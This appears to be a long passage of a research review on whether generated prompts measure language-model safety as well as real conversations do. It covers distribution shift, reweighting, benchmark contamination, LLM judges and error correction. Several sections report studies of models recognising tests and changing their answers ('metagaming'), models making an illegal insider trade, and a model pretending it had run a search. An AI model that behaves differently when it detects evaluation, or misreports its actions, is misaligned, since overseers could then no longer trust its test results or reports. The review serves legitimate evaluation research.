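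In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study at OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave a language model classifier two continuations of a coding task, one real and one with tool results simulated by another model, and asked it to pick the real one. At first, it mistook the simulated version for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. When the simulator also had access to the original conversation, the code and records of past tool results, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had alternately improved the simulator and the classifier over eight rounds, which makes the result more convincing than if a single weak classifier had failed. However, this result is for simulated tool results, and generated user requests may be easier or harder to spot. A target model may also notice that a prompt is a test, which the next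 section discusses.

### How much real prompts differ from one another

A distance between generated and real prompts is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart two sets of real prompts would be. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured this within WildChat. They divided English prompts from April 2023 to May 2024 into twelve consecutive periods, eight user groups and nine places, then compared samples of 1,000 prompts. They grouped users by first appearance in the data and number of prompts per day. Their framework, LENS, also measures how well a model trained on one part of the data answers prompts from another.

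| Samples compared | Average MAUVE | Comparisons lost by the model trained on other data |
|---|---|---|
| Random samples of all prompts | 0.96 | |
| Different user groups | 0.61 | 87% |
| Different periods | 0.54 | 44% |
| Different places | 0.05 | 88% |

A generated set that scored 0.5 against a log would be about as far from that log as prompts from different periods of WildChat are from each other, provided the developer used the same embeddings and sample sizes. A developer who knew only the random baseline of 0.96 might discard such a set as unrealistic.

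The score of 0.05 for places is surprisingly low, and geography may not fully explain it. Although the study kept only English prompts, its example from Paris is in French, so some of the difference may come from language. A few heavy users could also dominate the data for one city. Seegmiller and Preum read 30 pairs of prompts for each kind of split and found that heavy users often reused templates, and that later prompts tended to be longer and contain more formatting rules. A generator that imitates prompts from 2023 may therefore write in a style that users have since abandoned.

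The last column comes from a separate experiment. The researchers trained three small open models on data from one part of WildChat and compared each with an "oracle", the same base model trained on data from the part that supplied the test prompts. GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The non-oracle models lost 73% of comparisons on average, which the paper's abstract describes as a large drop in performance. But a model can lose a comparison by a small margin, so the 73% doesn't measure how much worse the answers were, and it doesn't measure safety.

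Prompts differed less between user groups than between periods, but the differences between user groups led to about twice as many losses. This may be partly because the experiments were designed differently. In the time experiment, the oracle's data covered both the later months and the earlier ones that the other model had trained on, whereas the two models in the user-group experiment trained on different people's prompts. Still, the results give a developer little reason to assume that a set of prompts with a smaller MAUVE distance from real use will give a more accurate unsafe rate.

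### Whether the difference changes the score

Running the same models on generated and real prompts is more informative than measuring the distance between the two sets. *NodeSyn* tests four models on human-written queries, queries from a language model given generic instructions, and queries from a Google pipeline that bases them on published documents about real harms. The table shows how often each model answered a medical question without any warning or statement of its role.

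| Model | Human-written | Generic generated | NodeSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.3% | 9.0% | 26.7% |
| B | 31.8% | 5.1% | 32.3% |
| C | 17.5% | 6.9% | 31.3% |
| D | 24.9% | 5.1% | 28.8% |

Generated prompts can evidently produce much lower or somewhat higher failure rates than human-written ones, and they can also change how models rank. Model B was the worst on human-written queries and tied for best on the generic ones, although the generic rates are so close that chance may have affected the order. Model C was the best on human-written queries and second worst on NodeSyn's.

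The human-written queries come from published medical datasets, not from chat logs, so we can't tell from the table which column is closest to what patients ask. The paper counts a higher failure rate as a success for its method, but a prompt set can have a high failure rate because it is realistic or because it is unusually difficult.

Rankings were much more consistent in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026). Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and a judge looked for any misaligned behaviour in the answers. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long synthetic conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order. This agreement is striking because many WildChat conversations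 are short and ordinary, and 3% of those sampled consist only of a greeting.

The choice of models probably explains some of the contrast with NodeSyn, which selected four models with similar abilities and release dates. The models in the Petri comparison came out over a longer period in which scores improved, so there were larger differences to detect. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that the agreement could arise because WildChat captures a general tendency that extends to serious misbehaviour, or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults such as invented facts and poor refusals. In the second case, the agreement is weak evidence about the rare behaviour that Petri was built to find. An OpenAI model judged the WildChat answers, and the researchers had to infer some of the model names in the Petri results from release dates.

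The study of 200 rewritten forum posts offers a more controlled comparison, since each generated text has a real counterpart with much the same content. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* tested nine models on the 184 pairs that passed its filter. Each model was asked to perform nine tasks on each text, such as translating or summarising it, and the researchers counted the tasks that led to a harmful answer. Vicuna showed the largest gap, averaging 4.101 harmful answers per original post and 4.005 per rewrite. Qwen3 averaged 4.905 on the originals and 4.972 on the rewrites. The paper reports no significant differences and concludes that synthetic data is suitable for its experiments.

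A nonsignificant result does not establish equivalence, because the data may also be compatible with a large difference. Suppose a model gets 184 pairs of real and generated requests for fake reviews. It gives unsafe answers only to the generated version in 25 pairs and only to the real version in 15, and treats both versions alike in the other 144. The unsafe rate is then 5.4 percentage points higher for the generated prompts, with a 95% interval from about −1.3 to 12.1. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but the true increase could be 12 points.

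To show equivalence, the developer decides in advance how large a difference is tolerable, for example 3 points, and checks that the whole interval lies between −3 and 3. The paper on forum posts gives neither a margin nor intervals. Its data might well pass the test, since Vicuna's gap of 0.096 tasks out of nine is only about 1 percentage point. If the difference within each pair had a standard deviation of 1.5 tasks, the interval for Vicuna would stay within about 3.5 points of zero.

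Even then, the conclusion would cover only faithful rewrites. The same classifier filtered the rewrites and graded the answers, so the remaining pairs were alike in what the classifier measured. For the main dataset, an uncensored model wrote its own harmful questions and then answered them, with no real posts to follow, so its texts could differ from real ones in ways the rewrites did not. The paper acknowledges that its test cases may differ from real use in tone, length, framing and intent, and says it aims to show that the weakness exists rather than how common it is. The evidence is adequate for that aim.

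### Machine-written dialects and personas

A generator can add variety that doesn't correspond to any real group of users. AIR-Bench 2024, the benchmark behind the refusal rates that Yu and colleagues corrected, has 5,694 prompts. Its developers had GPT-4o rewrite some of them in uncommon dialects. *On Air-Bench 2024*, a critical blog post, estimates from a quick sample that about a third of the prompts were rewritten this way.

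The post describes the results as caricatures. The five examples it prints are full of stock greetings and apostrophes marking every dropped letter, and one supposedly Australian prompt ends by praising Sydney for no apparent reason. People who write in their own dialect seldom mark it as a departure from standard spelling, and the Scottish Book Trust advises writers of Scots against such apostrophes. Human experts reviewed the prompts, but their background was in AI safety and policy, and according to the post they didn't speak the dialects. Five examples aren't enough to tell how many of the prompts have these faults, but a reviewer who spoke the dialect would presumably have caught the faults in the printed ones.

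The best defence of the benchmark, also given in the post, is that its developers only claimed to simulate how speakers might write. The prompts could then test whether unusual spelling weakens a model's refusals. That claim is much narrower than one about Jamaican or Scottish users. The post proposes checking whether the rewriting adds anything by correlating refusals of the rewritten prompts with refusals of the originals. A very high correlation would suggest that the dialect makes little difference. A low one would show that the spelling affects the model, but not that real dialect has the same effect. To find that out, a developer would need speakers to write the same requests in their own words.

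*Personas*, descriptions of imaginary users that a generator bases its prompts on, carry the same risk. *NodeSyn* cites earlier work in which generic personas reduced marginalised groups to stereotypes. If a generator portrays every older restaurant owner as confused by computers, the prompts test how a model treats that stereotype, and adding more such prompts won't make the sample more representative.

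### Correcting the mix by reweighting

When only the mix of types is wrong, a developer can correct the unsafe rate without writing new prompts. Suppose disguised requests make up 50% of a test but 5% of real harmful requests. The target model gives unsafe answers to 30% of disguised requests and 2% of open ones. The averages are

Test: 0.50 × 30% + 0.50 × 2% = 16%

Real use: 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.4%

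Each figure is correct for its own mix of prompts. The 3.4% is a share of harmful requests, so the share of all messages that lead to an unsafe answer would be far smaller.

Reweighting also changes which prompts affect the average most. If the test contains 100 prompts of each type, the 2% for open requests is based on two unsafe answers, which account for 1.9 of the average's 3.4 percentage points. A rough 95% interval for the average is 1% to 6%. The share of disguised requests is also uncertain because it must be estimated from logs. If that share were 2% instead of 5%, the average would be 2.6%, and if it were 15%, the average would be 6.2%.

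The method fails when the test lacks a type of request that people make. Suppose 10% of real harmful requests come up in long conversations and the test contains only single messages. The other 90% contribute 0.9 × 3.4%, or about 3.1 percentage points. The long conversations could contribute anything from 0 to 10 points, so the overall rate lies between 3.1% and 13.1%. Reweighting cannot narrow that range, because the developer has no answers from long conversations. This is the main reason to look for real prompts without a close generated match before reporting a reweighted score.

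Reweighting also leaves the unsafe rate within each type unchanged. If the generator's disguises succeed 30% of the time but those of real users only 10%, reweighting gives an average of 3.4% when the correct figure is 2.4%. A set like DiagAttack is likely to have this problem because its reviewer selected disguised prompts for their attack potential. Dividing the prompts into narrower types reduces the problem, but each type then has fewer prompts and needs its own estimate of how common it is. Reweighting doesn't help when the same text is harmful in the test but mostly harmless in use, unless people relabel the prompts first.

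### Production benchmarks

Test prompts taken from real conversations avoid a generator's habits, but they are still affected by how they are selected. OpenAI used real conversations from WildChat to test o1, its first reasoning model. For each category of its moderation classifier, it chose the 200 conversations whose last user message scored highest. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that these were about the easiest real examples OpenAI could have found, and a request that a classifier rates as extremely toxic is indeed unlikely to be subtle.

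OpenAI's later *production benchmarks* select in the opposite direction. In the system card for GPT-5 (the safety report that accompanies the model), OpenAI explained that recent models had become nearly perfect on its standard test and that it had created a harder one, with conversations it described as representative of production data. OpenAI was more careful in later cards. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) state that the prompts are challenging examples, built around cases that existing models did not yet handle ideally, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

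The GPT-5.4 card also reports a second set of estimates from more typical conversations. OpenAI took conversations broadly representative of recent GPT-5.2 traffic, had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply for each, and graded the new replies. It estimated that 99.9534% would comply with its harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 replies, before any additional safeguards.

Williams and colleagues tested how well typical conversations and challenging prompts forecast the misbehaviour of several GPT-5 models after release. In 13 cases, both methods gave a prediction and the real rate changed by at least half. The typical conversations predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases and the challenging prompts in 7, which is about chance. The challenging prompts also came from real conversations, so the poor forecasts can't be due to a generator. The way OpenAI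 selected the prompts is a more likely cause. Without evidence, there is little reason to expect prompts that are both generated and selected for difficulty to forecast better.

For GPT-5.4, replaying typical conversations did better than assuming no change from the previous model in only 11 of 20 categories, and the average error was no lower. In the worst case, the model used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The method predicted 1.7 instances of this behaviour per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Differences between the simulated and real software environments contributed more to the largest errors than changes in what users asked. Realistic prompts are therefore not enough if the model's answers also depend on search results, files or other tools.

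### Public logs and rare misuse

Researchers outside the companies have to rely on public logs, which are biased samples too. WildChat's users got free access to a chatbot in return for letting the collectors publish their conversations, so anyone planning a crime or going through a private crisis had a reason to go elsewhere. The conversations are also two to three years older than the usage OpenAI compared them with. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations that Sheahan and Carroll sampled had at most two user messages.

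WildChat was fairly informative about ordinary chat. When Williams and colleagues replayed its conversations with three GPT-5 models, the estimated rates of misbehaviour differed from the real ones by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Individual estimates could be much worse. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis of five models, 95% of the WildChat estimates fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors in six categories related to the work of agents, which is rare in WildChat, were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. Private logs also have gaps. OpenAI's main comparison left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data.

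Developers who generate prompts can also object that a test for rare or future misuse should not copy today's traffic. Williams and colleagues accept much of this argument. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. If a new model can do something its predecessors couldn't, old conversations may contain no requests for it. Williams and colleagues recommend keeping other tests for such risks. They also suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards.

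Developers can reweight a log that oversamples risky conversations because they know how much more often they sampled those conversations. Prompts written from a list of harms have no such sampling rate, so any weights have to come from another source. A generated test of future misuse can show how a model would respond to these requests, but not how often users will send them. The test doesn't need to resemble current logs, but its prompts must be ones that somebody might plausibly send. Developers can check this by keeping a dated copy of the generated set, comparing it with harmful requests collected after release, and counting how many of the predicted types appeared and how many real types the set missed.

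## Prompts that a model recognises as a test

A correctly labelled generated prompt can still fail to measure the target model's ordinary behaviour, because the model may respond to it differently than it would in ordinary use. The model may have seen the prompt or a close variant in training (*contamination*), or it may recognise from the prompt's format or scenario that it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*).

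### Published prompts in the training data

Contamination could make a model look safer than it is, for example if its developer trained it to refuse the prompts in a published benchmark. Henselmans and Libert (2026), in *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*, argue that it can also make a model look less safe. Their study for the Aithos Foundation used an insider-trading scenario that Scheurer and colleagues published in November 2023. In the scenario, an assistant under pressure to protect a company can make an illegal trade, as GPT-4 often did in the original experiments.

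The Aithos researchers wrote 200 variants that kept the illegal trade but changed the wording, structure or length. Equal numbers were much shorter, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer than the original. The researchers ran each prompt 100 times on each model and counted how often the model made the trade. *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* gives the full results, which the table summarises.

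| Model | Much shorter variants | Published prompt | Much longer variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Lower | Same as other prompts of its length | Higher |
| Mistral, Mistral 3, Claude Haiku 3, Qwen 2 | Mostly lower | High | Mostly lower |
| Qwen 3 | About 0% | About 31% | Very low |
| Llama 3.3 | Near 0% | Over 85% | Lower on average, but highly variable |

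The write-up is inconsistent about the last cell, since another passage reports that Llama 3.3 refused much longer variants almost every time. Aithos suggests that Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 became sensitive to the scenario because it was in their training data. However, the study infers this from the models' training cutoff dates, some of which are community estimates. The scenario also came with a canary string, a unique code that helps developers remove a text from training data, although copies without the code could still end up in that data.

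A simpler explanation is that the prompt's length, structure and framing happen to elicit the trade. Aithos suggests this for Claude Haiku 3, which also did worst near the published prompt, although its training data should predate the publication. The same could be true of Qwen 3. GPT-4 often failed on the published wording, so many rewordings would probably elicit failures less often, even in models that had never seen it. Qwen 3 also failed about as often on new variants of similar length, which suggests that it wasn't reacting to a memorised text.

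Llama 3.3's results fit the contamination account better, because its rate was highest on the exact prompt. But Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025), in *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, had already found that paraphrasing or reformatting an insider-trading scenario could move three models from 0% to between 70% and 88%. Since such changes can shift rates that much, a rate of 85% on one wording is weak evidence of training-data contamination.

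A stronger test would use a second scenario, written at the same time but never published. Suppose a model trained before the first scenario was published makes the trade in 40% of runs on the published scenario and 30% on the unpublished one, while a later model does so in 31% and 5%. The growth in the gap from 10 to 26 percentage points would be better evidence of contamination than the 31% alone, because a general improvement in the model should affect both scenarios. A single pair could still diverge by chance.

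### Fresh variants of an old template

A generator can easily replace published prompts with new ones, which removes exact copies from the test but may not remove the effect of contamination. If exposure caused Qwen 3's failures, new wordings of similar length did not prevent them.

A shared template can also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a benchmark contains 500 prompts that each ask for a plan for a restaurant's first month that includes ten invented reviews. A model trained on them may learn to refuse opening plans that include reviews. If the benchmark's developers then replace the restaurant with a hotel and the menu with a wine list, the model will probably refuse the new prompts too. It may still write fake reviews for an owner who asks for a newsletter that includes them.

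Publishing the generator's instructions could reveal almost as much as publishing the prompts. Anyone with ASTRAL's writing styles and persuasion techniques, for example, can produce as much similar training data as they like.

Developers can check whether models have learned a test's templates by holding back whole templates. If they write prompts from 20 templates and publish those from a random 10, later models should do about equally well on both halves. An unsafe rate of 5% on the published templates and 20% on the secret ones would suggest that the models had learned the published ones. Holding back random prompts wouldn't reveal this, because every template would appear in both halves.

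### Recognising a test when asked

A model can recognise a test, say so in its reasoning, and change its answer as a result. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses that these are separate events, and researchers measure them in different ways.

The most direct way to test whether a model recognises a test is to show it a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They reported the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best result among Needham and colleagues' nine models was 0.83 overall and 0.95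 for transcripts of agents at work.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues extended the method to newer models, using 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. They chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20, because a fixed set underestimated the AUROC of some models by up to 0.08. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 across 12 models, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "test" at least 90% of the time to each question chosen for it.

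Asking about a test may make the model suspicious. If the question raised every score equally, the AUROC wouldn't change, since it depends only on the order of the scores. But if it mainly raised the scores of ambiguous real conversations, the AUROC would be too low. The assistant's replies in the transcripts can also affect the result. All the models that judged real conversations rated those with replies by Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic, and the identity of the replying model explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores. A developer who compares generated prompts with a log should therefore have the same model reply to both.

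### Recognising a test unprompted

Williams and colleagues measured both kinds of recognition in GPT-5.2. They asked separate copies of the model to label its transcripts, and used two monitors to check its reasoning for unprompted remarks. One monitor looked for statements that the model was in a test, and the other looked for *metagaming*, or reasoning about how its behaviour would be overseen or judged. "Replayed" conversations are real ones for which the model wrote a new final reply.

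| Source of the transcripts | Labelled a test when asked | Mentioned a test unprompted | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The measures can differ widely, as they did on the tests for reward hacking (earning a good score without doing the task properly). The model labelled every one of these transcripts a test when asked, but mentioned a test unprompted in only 1.2% of them. The researchers expected the zero for SWE-Bench because the second column concerns tests of alignment. When asked, the model relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of its mistakes on real conversations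 involved homework or users who were trying out the chatbot. None of the test collections consisted of generated requests for harmful content, so these percentages may not apply to a set like DiagAttack.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this in the internal activations of six open models. They took 16 pairs of prompts that presented the same task either as a real user's request or as part of an evaluation, and averaged the difference in activations:

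v = (1/16) Σ (a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻))

Here a(x) is the vector of activations at the end of prompt x, xᵢ⁺ is the real-use version and xᵢ⁻ is the test version. They then scored new prompts by how far their activations pointed along v. At the best layer of each model, these scores separated WildChat prompts from those of MASK, an honesty benchmark, with an AUROC above 0.7. But a judge found signs of test awareness, including weak or ambiguous ones, in at most 6.1% of any model's answers to MASK, and the scores hardly predicted which answers these were.

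This is evidence that counting a model's remarks about being tested misses some of its recognition of tests, but it doesn't show how much. WildChat and MASK prompts also differ in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues argue that these differences are unlikely to explain the result because they used matched pairs, but they also cite Devbunova (2026), who warns that prompt format can distort this kind of measurement.

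### Whether recognition changes the answer

Recognising a test distorts a model's score only if the model also behaves differently when it recognises the test. Let r be the share of test answers in which the model recognises the test. For the same prompts, let u₀ be its unsafe rate when it does not recognise the test and u₁ its unsafe rate when it does. As with prompts that lost their intent, the measured rate is a weighted average of u₀ and u₁, so it is lower than u₀ by r(u₀ − u₁).

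If the model recognises 99% of the prompts as a test but answers them as it would otherwise, recognition does not distort the measured rate of unsafe answers. If it recognises 30% and this lowers its rate of unsafe answers on those prompts by 20 percentage points, the test understates the overall rate by 6 points.

*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) reports how often Qwen3-32B refused harmful requests when it did and did not mention being tested. The study used the 55 requests from a larger set that most often led the model to mention a test, and collected 500 answers to each. The model refused 34.7% of the time when it mentioned no test, 42.6% when it described the user as testing its abilities, and 79.8% when it described the user as testing its limits. It mentioned some kind of test in about a third of the answers, and refused in about 62% of those. If recognising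 the test caused the whole 27-point difference between answers with and without a mention, it raised the overall refusal rate by about 9 points (0.33 × 27), on prompts chosen because they often led to such mentions.

An alarming prompt can make a model both suspect a test and refuse. When every prompt counts equally, the gap between answers that don't mention a test and those that mention testing limits falls from 45 points to 35, so differences between prompts explain part of it. Zhuang and Aranguri therefore inserted sentences about being tested into the model's reasoning. Compliance rates differed by 21.9 points between a sentence about testing the model's ability to follow complex instructions and one about testing its ability to refuse. The paper is inconsistent about which sentence increased compliance. The experiment also compared kinds of suspicion with each other rather than with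 no suspicion, so it can't confirm the 9-point difference.

Findings differ on how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, state that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. It also cites work by Knecht and colleagues that found at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. The effect seems to depend on the model and the behaviour under test, so a developer can't assume that an easily recognised benchmark makes every model look safer.

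A model may refuse a disguised harmful request because it suspects that the user is testing its limits. Real attackers may do this too, so the model could refuse in deployment as well. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, measured suspicion of manipulation separately from suspicion of a safety test. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 seldom expressed a firm belief in either. A developer who combined the two measures could mistake ordinary caution for a fault in the benchmark.

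### Replaying real conversations

Evaluators can avoid most artificial cues by starting from real conversations. OpenAI called an early version of this approach *production evaluations*. Unlike the production benchmarks, it uses a representative sample. Williams and colleagues drew user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to that message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searched the replies for unfamiliar misbehaviour, and graders with fixed instructions counted the known kinds. After the model's release, the researchers applied the same graders to its real conversations and compared the rates.

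Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, the logarithms of the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91. Some misbehaviour is far more common than the rest in every model, so the correlation could be high even if the method predicts changes between models poorly. The audit did better at finding a new problem. Applied in retrospect, it would have revealed the browser-as-calculator behaviour before GPT-5.1, the first model to show it, was released.

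Replayed conversations also looked like real use to GPT-5.2, as the table shows. The test was favourable because GPT-5.2 had written the earlier replies in those conversations. A new model would be continuing conversations that contain another model's replies. When Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages, which model wrote the original replies still explained 8.4% to 11.3% of the variance in recognition scores. The close match for GPT-5.2 may therefore not hold for another company's model.

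The method also raises privacy concerns. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from users who allowed it to use their data for improving models, automatically removed identifying information and published only aggregate results. A conversation can still contain a story that a friend would recognise. That is a good reason not to release it, but it means outsiders can't check the graders' decisions. Public conversations avoid this problem, though outside researchers usually can't see a commercial model's full reasoning. In Sheahan and Carroll's tests on WildChat, hiding the reasoning from the judge raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

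The other major drawback of a replay is that it can miss rare harms. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and assumed that the audit would catch any kind that occurred at least ten times. A kind that occurs once in 35,000 replies would appear about 20 times on average, and almost certainly at least ten times. The audit could miss anything much rarer, and so could a replay of the same size.

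Suppose one message in 20,000 asks for fake restaurant reviews. A million replayed conversations would contain about 50 such requests, and with an unsafe rate of 15%, seven or eight would get an unsafe answer. The 95% interval for that rate would run from roughly 8% to 27%. With 1,000 generated requests, a developer could narrow the interval to about 13% to 17%, but it would apply only to fake-review requests as the generator writes them.

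## Scoring the answers and estimating the error

The intervals in the last example assumed a judge that makes no mistakes. Real judges miss some unsafe answers and flag some safe ones. Transposed prompts probably make both errors more likely, because the harmful part sits inside a long, mostly ordinary answer.

### What the judge has to know

A model asked to plan a restaurant's opening month might return a rota, a menu, a budget and ten positive reviews signed by invented diners. A judge told only to decide whether the output is harmful could easily classify it as a harmless marketing plan. The judge's instructions need to specify what the source prompt asked for, what would count as harm in an answer, and what is exempt because it only resembles the harm.

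| Information | Entry for the opening-month prompt |
|---|---|
| Original intent | Favourable reviews by invented diners, to be posted as genuine |
| Unsafe | At least one review that the owner could post, or advice on making invented reviews look genuine |
| Exempt | A plan without the reviews, text marked as a placeholder, or a message inviting real diners to write |

The words "at least one" specify in advance how to score a model that writes two reviews and then stops. Without such a rule, two careful judges could score the same answer differently.

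Zhou and colleagues gave their judge the original request with each answer. A person also labelled 185 of the answers as safe or unsafe, and the judge's agreement with those labels, corrected for chance, was 0.86. It was 0.92 for English answers, 0.82 for Chinese and 0.81 for mixed language, so the judge was slightly less accurate outside English. A detector that searched for fixed phrases marked fewer than 1% of answers unsafe and missed most of the harmful ones.

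Li and colleagues had a model write separate criteria for each of the 3,489 DiagSafe prompts. Each prompt has an average of 4.5 yes-or-no questions about specific harms, and each question has its own exemptions. An answer counts as unsafe if the judge says yes to at least one question and no exemption applies. Eight further questions, the same for every prompt, measure usefulness on a scale from 0 to 3, which helps to distinguish cautious models from incapable ones. GPT-OSS-120B had consistently low unsafe rates but mostly scored below 1.5 for usefulness, which suggests that it refused often. Llama-3.1-8B scored about as low for usefulness but still gave unsafe answers 41% of the time.

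### DiagSafe's comparison of judges

To test whether the criteria help, Li and colleagues had three safety experts label 236 answers as safe or unsafe. The experts saw the description of the harm category but not the criteria for the prompt. All three agreed on 231 answers, and Li and colleagues used the majority label as the standard. The table shows how often three language models matched the experts under different instructions.

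| What the judge received | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.5-9B | Hy3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general instruction | 80.5% | 85.2% | 87.3% |
| The description of the harm category | 82.6% | 84.7% | 86.9% |
| Criteria written for the prompt | 89.4% | 90.3% | 95.3% |

Four trained safety classifiers agreed with the experts on 69.1% to 87.3% of the answers. One of them, Qwen3Guard, has a middle label, "controversial". Its agreement was 87.3% when that label counted as unsafe and 80.9% when it counted as safe.

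Hy3 also wrote the criteria, which may have helped it to apply them. But the criteria also raised agreement by 8.9 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 5.1 points for Qwen3.5-9B, which had not written them, so the benefit of criteria for each prompt seems real. Some of Hy3's lead over the other judges could still come from reading its own text, although it was also the best judge with the other two instructions. The 95% interval for Hy3's agreement, based on 236 answers, is about 92% to 97%.

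Judges did better when the criteria spelled out in advance what a description of harm meant for a particular prompt. Judges that received the description itself did hardly better than judges with a general instruction, as the middle row of the table shows. This suggests that the criteria did more than teach the judge the experts' standard, even though the experts and the criteria relied on the same descriptions.

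The criteria also raised agreement among the judges, from 80–91% of answers under the general instruction to 93–95%. This is weaker evidence, because judges can share a mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of four older judges, found several kinds of harmful request on which the judges were nearly unanimous but people disagreed with them. If the criteria for a prompt omit a harm, every judge that follows them will miss it too. Experts reviewed 252 sets of criteria and accepted 251, so obvious omissions are probably rare.

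### Instructions that judges do not follow

A judge may not apply an exemption written into its instructions. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges with altered definitions of safety. One definition made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe, and another made even neutral information about a harmful topic unsafe. On prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, these definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%. The judges were also about as accurate with no definition as with the ordinary one, so they seem to have relied on what they had learned in training.

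The judges could follow an unfamiliar rule when it did not conflict with that training. Most of them scored perfectly when the rule made ball sports the only unsafe topic. The exceptions were the Claude models and a small Cohere model, which misjudged 15% to 45% of the prompts that were truly harmful but unrelated to sport. When Alloula and colleagues replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the altered definitions as they had with the original labels.

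These experiments mainly concern labelling prompts, though the researchers found a similar pattern for answers. The findings fit DiagSafe's result that describing the harm category hardly helped. A narrow question, such as whether the answer contains a review signed by an invented diner, may make a judge rely less on its own definition of harm, but neither study tested this explanation. A developer can check a particular judge by giving it twenty exempt answers, such as reviews marked as placeholder text, and counting how many it flags.

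Facts helped judges more than definitions did. On 194 English prompts with slang or events from after July 2024, a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 by 0.06. Explanations of unrelated terms did not noticeably hurt performance. If a transposed prompt uses recent drug slang or the name of a local review site, the developer should explain it to the judge.

### Correcting the unsafe rate

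Agreement with people is not enough to correct an unsafe rate, because missed harm and false alarms push the rate in opposite directions. *Sensitivity* is the share of unsafe answers that the judge flags. *Specificity* is the share of safe answers that it leaves unflagged. Let u be the unsafe rate that careful human labelling would find and m the rate that the judge reports. Then

m = sensitivity × u + (1 − specificity) × (1 − u)

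and solving for u gives

u = (m + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge flags 135 of 1,000 answers, m is 13.5%. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, u is then 0.085 / 0.85, or 10%. The counts match, because the judge flags 90 of the 100 unsafe answers and 45 of the 900 safe ones, for a total of 135. This u still includes any prompts that lost their harmful intent, so the developer has to correct for wrong prompt labels separately.

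Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and showed when the uncorrected rate is too high or too low. With the error rates in the example, the measured rate m is too high when the true rate u is below 33% and too low when u is above it. True rates of 10% and 50% would be measured as 13.5% and 47.5%, so a fivefold difference would appear to be about 3.5-fold. If Li and colleagues' judge made errors at the same rates on both prompt sets, the true contrast between DiagBase and DiagAttack would therefore be larger than they reported.

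The correction needs sensitivity and specificity separately, which an agreement figure doesn't provide. Hy3 disagreed with the experts on 11 of the 236 answers. If 59 of the answers were unsafe and all 11 errors were unsafe answers marked safe, sensitivity would be 81% and specificity 100%, and a measured rate of 30% would be corrected to 37%. If all 11 were instead safe answers marked unsafe, the same 30% would be corrected to 25%.

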